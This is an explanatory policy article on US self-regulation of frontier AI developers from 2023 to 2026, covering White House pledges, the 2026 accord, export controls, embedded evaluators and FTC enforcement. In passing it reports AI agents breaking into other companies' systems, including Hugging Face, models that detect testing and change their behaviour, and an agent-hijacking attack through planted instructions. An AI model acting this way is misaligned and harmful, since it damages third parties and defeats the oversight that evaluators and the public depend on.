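# Self-regulation and voluntary commitments by AI developers in the United States: the case for, the case against, and the comparison with social media

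## How the United States came to rely on AI developers' own promises

Under self-regulation, an industry or company sets, applies and checks the rules for its own conduct without a legal duty to do so. This is the main form of oversight for the most advanced artificial intelligence in the United States. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They mostly decide for themselves which dangers to test for, how to test and when a model is safe enough to release. Twice, in July 2023 and September 2026, a president has brought their leaders to the White House and obtained a list of promises instead of a law.

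Supporters think relying on developers' own promises suits a technology that changes every few months and in which the United States wants to lead. Critics think competing companies are poor judges of their own safety, and many point to social media, where Congress largely left the platforms to police themselves while a generation of teenagers signed up. Much of the disagreement is about what the companies have promised and to whom, which has changed more than once since 2023.

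### Between self-policing and licensing

Under the least restrictive policy, a company polices itself and has no obligation to outsiders, not even to disclose its rules. The next step is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no statute requires and that carries no penalty of its own if the company breaks it. Journalists and customers can still press the company to keep its promise, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company whose public claims deceive consumers.

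Legally backed commitments are further along the range. The company still writes the promise or safety plan, but a law requires it to publish the plan, follow it or submit it to an audit. California's 2025 law on frontier developers is roughly of this kind. Licensing is at the far end. It bars a company from releasing a product until a public authority approves it, as with drugs in the United States. Sanger (2026) remarked that it is hard to find another industry that could do so much harm and that the government trusts to regulate itself.

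Unlike self-regulation, which companies carry out themselves, a "light-touch" approach is a government policy of writing few binding rules in advance and relying on company promises, existing law and the market. A government that takes this approach may still support more regulation later. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the position as limited intervention until evidence showed that existing law was inadequate.

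### The Biden pledges

On July 21, 2023, seven companies made eight promises to the Biden White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. The companies promised to:

1. Test models before major releases by red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. Company staff and outside experts would both take part, and the tests would cover weapons, hacking, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.
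2. Share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for instance through bounties.
5. Develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognise AI-made sound and images.
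6. Publish a report on every significant new model, with its abilities, limits and safety tests. Developers usually call such a report a system card.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

These promises differ greatly in weight. An outsider can check whether a company published a report, but can hardly check whether it gave something "priority". The last promise describes what the companies hoped to sell anyway. In FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America similarly criticized the commitments as broad and not "game-changing".

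The scope clause also limited promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. These promises therefore did not cover the systems people were already using. On the day the commitments were announced, O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some of them called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

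Eight more companies joined on September 12, 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The text they accepted, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered models stronger than the signing company's own best model, while the July text had covered models stronger than the industry's best. Under the July wording, firms well behind the leaders might never have built a model that the commitments covered. The September text also softened a line, so that companies would look at the listed dangers "where relevant" to a model's abilities and use. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Elon Musk's company xAI never publicly joined.

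Biden's officials presented the voluntary commitments as a step toward law, not a substitute for it. The July document called the pledges "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies said they meant to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect. In September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a bridge to government action.

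On October 30, 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of it assigned tasks to federal agencies, but one part bound companies. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the order required red-teaming and reports to the government for certain powerful models that could pose a serious security risk. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Until officials wrote a better test, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute to write standards and test models. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center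 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The next round of promises was international. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group differed from the White House signatories and included xAI as well as firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework describing which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. No White House text from 2023 or 2026 contains such a rule. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, and nobody had the power to enforce them.

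### Trump's orders and the fight over state laws

After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen White House signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Inflection AI, Scale AI and Nvidia said their positions had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and several others sent general statements about working with the new administration. Researchers have since tried to score how well the companies had kept their promises up to then. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the duty to report. The written pledges remained, but the officials who had collected them had left.

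The administration gave its reasons that July in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, arguing that the private sector had to be free of red tape if the country was to lead in AI. By then the dispute in Washington had shifted to the states, which were passing AI laws while Congress passed none. Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that summer's large tax and spending bill, but on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The senators had many motives, so the margin is weak evidence that they wanted strict rules. It did show that almost no senator would publicly defend blocking state laws without a federal replacement.

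Trump then tried to counter state AI laws by executive order, which cannot strike down a state statute but can direct federal agencies to work against one. In December 2025, his order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and identify those that a new Justice Department task force should challenge. The list had to include laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment. Disclosure requirements are central to most legally backed commitments, so the order targeted those commitments as well as licensing.

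In March 2026 the White House (2026) proposed a legislative framework to Congress. It called for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter, and proposed no new regulatory body. Congress has not enacted it.

In June 2026 Trump moved the other way by signing Executive Order 14409, on AI and security. Its central provision, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), was that a group under the National Security Agency was to design a framework through which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that an earlier outline had allowed ninety days and that the order explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial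 Intelligence* likewise describes the scheme as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

In practice, the United States may rely less on developers' promises than the order and other published documents suggest. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Trump has taken control of model releases through the "functional equivalent" of a licensing regime, with no explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. That secrecy makes the claim hard to test. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government met the leading developers in August to clear up confusion about the rules, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about not being kept informed.

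### The accord of September 29, 2026

By September the administration faced a problem it had earlier dismissed. Over the summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other companies' systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases. The midterm elections were weeks away. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cited a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails.

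The idea for a response came from industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that he spoke with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat beside him at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a White House lunch on September 29, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, gathered support for it. Two people familiar with the meeting said administration officials also helped shape the text.

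The one-page result is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (Trump ordered agencies that same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Besides Trump, six people signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), and Huang of Nvidia. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch but did not sign. Neither did executives of AMD and Palantir who were there, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

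Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) both reproduce most of the wording, and they agree on its substance. The signatories undertook to put in place four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
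2. An internal checking team. It makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problem.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator, which independently assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The signatories wrote that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them, and that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The signatories' position under Trump is a retreat from 2023, when Biden's White House said that managing the risks would require new laws.

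The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland points out that the companies wrote that they "should" adopt the four layers, a weaker verb than "will", though the closing sentence does commit each of them. More seriously, the accord sets no penalties and no means of enforcement, and it leaves open who chooses the auditors and by what standard they judge, as NDTV Profit (2026) noted. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. The auditors' reports go to the board, and nothing in the four layers obliges a company to publish the findings or to hold a model back because of them.

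Sanger wrote that the companies had gone beyond the Biden pledges in one respect, by agreeing to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. But the accord provides only for an independent party to assess whether a company's controls work, which could mean an embedded team or a short visit once a year. The clause was still a real change of position for the administration. Eastland reported that officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters tend to favour slower AI development. Eastland also reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The companies gave up less. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* observed that they were already taking some of the steps or had promised them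 before.

### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. Trump handed the follow-up to a task force. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. On December 3 it met the six companies and agreed on a timetable.

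The White House statement quoted by CNA (2026) lists five promises, four of which the companies made without qualification. They agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will put the internal controls into effect, all by December 31, 2026. They also "committed" to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. For the fifth, they said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance.

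Some of the firm dates also require less than they seem to. A company can meet the third December deadline by publishing a plan before any control is running, and each company writes its own minimum standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any outsider has assessed anything.

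### The 2023 and 2026 texts compared

| Point | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies, later sixteen | Six companies and the president |
| Models in scope | Models stronger than the industry's best (July text) or the company's own best (September text) | "Frontier models", with no threshold |
| Testing | Red-teaming before major releases | Monitoring during training and deployment |
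| Outsiders' role | Experts help attack the models; finders of flaws earn rewards | An auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
| Board of directors | No role | Independent committee receives all reports |
| Public reports | One for each significant new model | None in the four layers |
| Information for governments | Yes, through a shared forum | None in the four layers |
| Weight security, watermarks, bias research | Yes | None in the four layers |
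| Future law | Promises last until regulation replaces them | Codifying the steps "may make sense" |
| Penalties | None | None |
| Deadlines | None; promises apply at once | None in the text; five dates agreed in December |

The two lists overlap less than the common description of the accord as a repeat of 2023 suggests. In 2023 the companies promised things that outsiders could see, such as reports, watermarks and bounties. In 2026 they promised an internal chain of command, like the one a bank or listed company has for its accounts. That chain may well catch more failures than a watermark would, but it is harder to observe from outside, so the public has less evidence of whether a company kept its promise.

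### Why Washington took this road

The United States relies on AI developers' promises in large part because Congress has passed no general AI law, although Biden's White House said it would pursue one and Trump's has sent Congress its own proposal. Without a statute, a president can direct federal agencies, stretch older laws such as the Defense Production Act, or ask companies for voluntary commitments. A successor can quickly revoke an executive order, as Trump did in January 2025. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that Biden's team knew even then that voluntary pledges would not be enough, and that this was why the executive order followed.

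Trump's officials preferred promises to rules because they feared that rules would slow the industry and hand the lead to China. On the day of the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology and that there was no second place in the contest with China. At a summit in New Delhi earlier in 2026, his technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, Common Dreams reported. MeriTalk noted that the summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". The hacking incidents and the polls made it awkward for the White House to do nothing, and an accord let it respond without writing rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the accord made self-regulation Washington's formal answer to the AI safety failures.

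Both administrations also found that federal rules could not keep up with new models, a difficulty Sanger puts at the centre of both agreements. The July 2023 agreement used GPT-4 and Claude 2 as its measure of danger, and within about a year several companies had models that passed that mark. Biden's order used a fixed amount of computing power, which also goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation. The 2026 agreement names no models or thresholds, so it will not go out of date in the same way, but each company now decides for itself which of its models count as frontier models.

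## What developers report about themselves, and who can check it

Each developer decides which of its models count as frontier models and controls most of what outsiders learn about them. It holds the models, the test results and the logs of what the models did in training and use. Anyone can question the public version of a model, but almost nobody outside the company can see the earlier versions, the tests the model failed during development or the stronger models that staff use in-house. Most of what the public knows about a model's dangers is therefore self-reported by the company that makes it.

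Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

Federal law gives outsiders few ways to check what AI developers report about themselves. A bank examiner can read a bank's books, and a drug maker has to send its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell the drug. No federal statute gives any agency a comparable general right to examine AI models, or the power to license them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but both act case by case and usually after something has gone wrong.

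In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded that Anthropic's own public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, interviewed employees, and read the public report alongside a private version. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because AI was doing some of the work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of the conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI had sped things up.

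This is one report by one company, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates, so outsiders cannot fully check METR either. It is still a rare case in which someone could compare a public self-report with the records behind it, and the public version was too mild. METR (2026) had also judged that the section on AI doing AI research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

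Even a company that reported everything could mislead itself and others. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve that problem.

### One model, from training to release, and a later incident

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. The first document covering it, OpenAI's safety framework, is older than the model. The company wrote this document, called the Preparedness Framework, and can rewrite it. Outsiders can read it and compare it with other companies' frameworks, but none of them has to approve it.

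Training produces logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive points) but usually no public document, and staff may already be using the model at that stage. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before it is released.

Before release, OpenAI ran its own tests and let some outsiders run theirs. METR published a summary of its evaluation on June 26. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, looked for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate), according to its *Scheming research*. Its comparison included pre-release versions. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods, but the company still picks the teams and writes the system card. When the Future of Life Institute (2025),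 which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked about an earlier model, o3, OpenAI answered that it reports outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

OpenAI also showed federal officials its plans and GPT-5.6's abilities before releasing the model. At their request, it opened the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners. It could not launch the model broadly until July 8, when the administration gave it a "green light", in the words of an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

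The last document appears only if something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit to investigate. They initially got two days on site and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below a human researcher's. No general federal rule required OpenAI to let them in, though California law requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state.

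| Step | Document or notice | Who writes it | Who outside can check it | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety framework | The developer | Anyone can read it; nobody outside approves it | The developer, by applying its own thresholds |
| Training and in-house use | Logs and internal test results, usually unpublished | The developer | Evaluators whom the developer admits | The developer's executives or board |
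| Tests before release | Internal results; some evaluators' summaries | The developer and its invited evaluators | CAISI and evaluators, by agreement | The developer's executives or board |
| Government preview | Unpublished notice to federal officials | The developer | Federal agencies | Formally only the developer, though officials got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| Release | System card | The developer | Anyone can test the public model, but not the internal evidence | The Commerce Department, if it uses export controls |
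| Incident | Incident disclosure | The developer, and sometimes the victim | The victim, invited investigators, law enforcement | The developer can withdraw the model; Commerce can restrict it |

OpenAI has said since 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch, but the committee gets most of its information from the company it oversees.

### Government testing by agreement

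CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, can examine a model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot delay a release. Its tests can still be useful, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows. In July 2025 the company worked with CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team had early access, which helped it learn how the system worked, and it later tested the released version by attacking it.

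The team found two new security flaws and at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. Then it combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

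That is a good result for voluntary testing, since a government team found something serious and the company welcomed it. But the account is OpenAI's own, and the team was attacking a product that customers already had. Because the testing is voluntary, a company with more to hide could decline it.

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a separate process for the AI models most capable of hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days. Officials and the developer then choose "trusted partners" who get the model early so they can better secure critical infrastructure.

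The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping people make biological weapons would fall outside the scheme unless it could also hack. The order creates no legally enforceable rights, so neither a developer nor a member of the public could sue over how officials run it.

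An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, praised the order for creating the basic structure of a workable mandatory review but faulted the administration for not making it binding. Trump had withdrawn an earlier draft hours before its signing ceremony in May because he was concerned that it could slow American firms in the race with China. Some in the industry had pushed to shorten the draft's access period from 90 days to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

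In July the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the government had still not released the framework's procedures, standards or definitions. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models officials have examined or what they found, and must rely on the government's word as well as the developer's.

### The export controls of June 12

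The administration was influencing model releases before the order. In the spring, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, its strongest model at hacking. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House apparently feared that the wrong people would get access to the model's abilities and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

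Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version for the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone. Stratfor reported that Commerce cleared Mythos for a small set of organisations on June 26. According to Lawfare, both models returned on July 1.

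The Center for American Progress bases much of its argument about licensing in practice on this episode. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and under a law Congress wrote for another purpose.

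The evidence for this view is strong for Anthropic and weaker for other companies, and the public record covers only two companies over a few weeks. Nobody has shown that OpenAI agreed out of fear, though that is a natural interpretation. The Center for American Progress also acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

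It is hard to call the scheme voluntary when officials can remove a product from the market. A licensing statute would normally set criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. In June, officials had a licensing system's power to block products, but developers had none of these protections.

Even the toughest federal action against a frontier model seems to have started with another company's report rather than the government's own tests. According to Transformer, the apparent trigger was a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

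### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Such access would let evaluators see a model during training and talk to the people who build it.

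The companies then bargained over the terms. As late as October 5, both were seeking strict editorial control because they feared leaks of trade secrets, people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

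Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The nonprofit lab Transluce gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes the lab's own six-week project.

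| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff, with company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | A separate scope for each assessor; OpenAI rules on Transluce's requests for more |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; limits on which staff assessors can talk to |
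| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined; METR can publicly question a redaction | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can say how this affected their conclusions |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance; its protocols provide for disclosure periods |

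METR's terms at Anthropic are much closer to what the two chief executives promised, but they are the best that Anthropic offers. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier for now.

Transluce stated that its access at OpenAI was not comparable to an employee's. It is barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which matters because a company's strongest models are often the ones it has not released. Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but not to the public. It has also promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

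Apollo Research will send a team of six to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The blogger thezvi describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is a serious gap, because the auditor promised in the September accord is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work.

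Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but they also know the company from the inside. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing, and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

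Funding is a further difficulty. METR relies on donations and takes no fees from developers, although they give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce is not charging OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic, however, will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. With that much at stake, Accenture may find it hard to criticize Anthropic bluntly, whatever the contract allows.

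In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and later a METR employee and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises, though short, exposed new weaknesses. But evaluators at these companies cannot hold back a model, so their influence depends on what they can publish and whether anyone acts on the findings.

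### When a broken promise counts as deception

Federal law provides one way to punish a company for breaking a voluntary promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

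Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every major model before release, and then releases one that no outsider has tested. The claim is specific, and a hospital choosing an AI system might well rely on it. The FTC could compel the company to hand over the records that would show whether the claim was true.

Most safety promises would give the FTC a weaker case, because their vague wording makes them hard to check and a breach hard to prove. The signatories of the 2026 accord can also write minimum standards that they already meet. Their lawyers could argue that the companies made the promise to the president and that no customer relied on it, although that defence weakens once a company repeats the promise in its marketing. It would also be hard to show that the promises were material to customers, since few people choose a chatbot for its biosecurity tests. If a company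 changes its safety framework before departing from the old version, the FTC would have to argue that the old wording was still misleading customers.

The FTC has enforced voluntary promises elsewhere. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking and had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry code of conduct. The FTC could seek that penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. A first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act usually brings an order to stop and no fine.

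The FTC has also acted against false claims about AI products. In 2024 it brought a case against Evolv, which sells AI security scanners, over claims about how well they detected weapons. That case concerned a product's performance rather than how a company tests or controls a frontier model. The FTC appears never to have brought a deception case against a frontier developer for breaking a safety promise. It opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023, according to press reports that July, but no public complaint seems to have followed. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan then told the agency to review investigations begun under Biden to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

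States can sue under their own consumer protection laws without waiting for the federal government. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta counted the Hugging Face break-in among 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet ruled on those allegations.

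## The case for self-regulation

The main defenders of self-regulation are the Trump White House, House Speaker Mike Johnson, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. They disagree about how serious the dangers of AI are. Trump dismissed the AI chiefs' fears as a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, while Johnson has said that some guardrails are necessary. But they all think strict rules from Congress now would do more harm than good.

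The companies are less consistent supporters. Six of them signed the 2026 accord, but OpenAI had already published its own blueprint for a federal framework that June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through the blueprint provision by provision.

### Promises can change as fast as the models

A company can rewrite a promise in a week, whereas Congress can take years to pass a statute and decades to amend it. A House task force spent most of 2024 on principles and ideas for AI legislation, and a Senate group published a 31-page statement that May. On the day of the accord, Speaker Mike Johnson said the leading labs were now so far ahead that much of this work had been "rendered obsolete" (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026).

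But a law need not contain technical details. *Trump’s AI Accord*, in the National Law Review, pointed out that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may age much better than a rule about how to build a model. A statute that required the accord's four layers would be no more rigid than the accord. A company that is free to rewrite a promise can also weaken it.

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that legislators rarely stop at general duties. A bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Biden's 2023 order used the same number as a stopgap. The threshold only decides which companies the bill covers, but its reuse suggests that policymakers in Washington keep using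 numbers after the original reasons for them no longer apply.

### Developers know more than officials

Johnson told CNN on September 13 that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people at the frontier to understand the technology (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). The executive branch is also short of expertise. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 by a former White House staffer who contributed to the AI Action Plan, reported that nobody the author knew in the administration had frontier AI experience. The administration had hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, but fired that person within days. CAISI's other staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model.

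But the government can replace the experts it fires. CAISI's testers found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, so federal staff can find such problems when officials let them.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" of improvement and called for a partnership with government to make outside evaluators permanent. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Fortune (2026) explained that goodwill might not be enough, because a company that slows down when its rival does not has "simply lost ground" and the world is no safer.

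Johnson answered that the companies could slow down whenever they liked and that "they don't need the government to tell them", according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). At least one example supports him. The day before the accord, OpenAI cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed the company's safety standards in internal tests, Arab News reported. Still, withdrawing one flawed product does not show that a company would hold back a good one while its competitors went ahead.

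Johnson made a better point when he told CNN that the companies "all have very different ideas" about guardrails. If the experts disagree, Congress cannot simply enact their recommendations. But such disagreement would also be a problem for self-regulation, because the companies would have to agree on common standards themselves.

### Early rules can fix the wrong practice

If Congress had turned the 2023 commitments into law, the central safety duty would have been red-teaming before release. By January 2025, METR was already arguing that tests at that stage were not enough. Companies would have been legally required to keep organising their safety work around the wrong moment.

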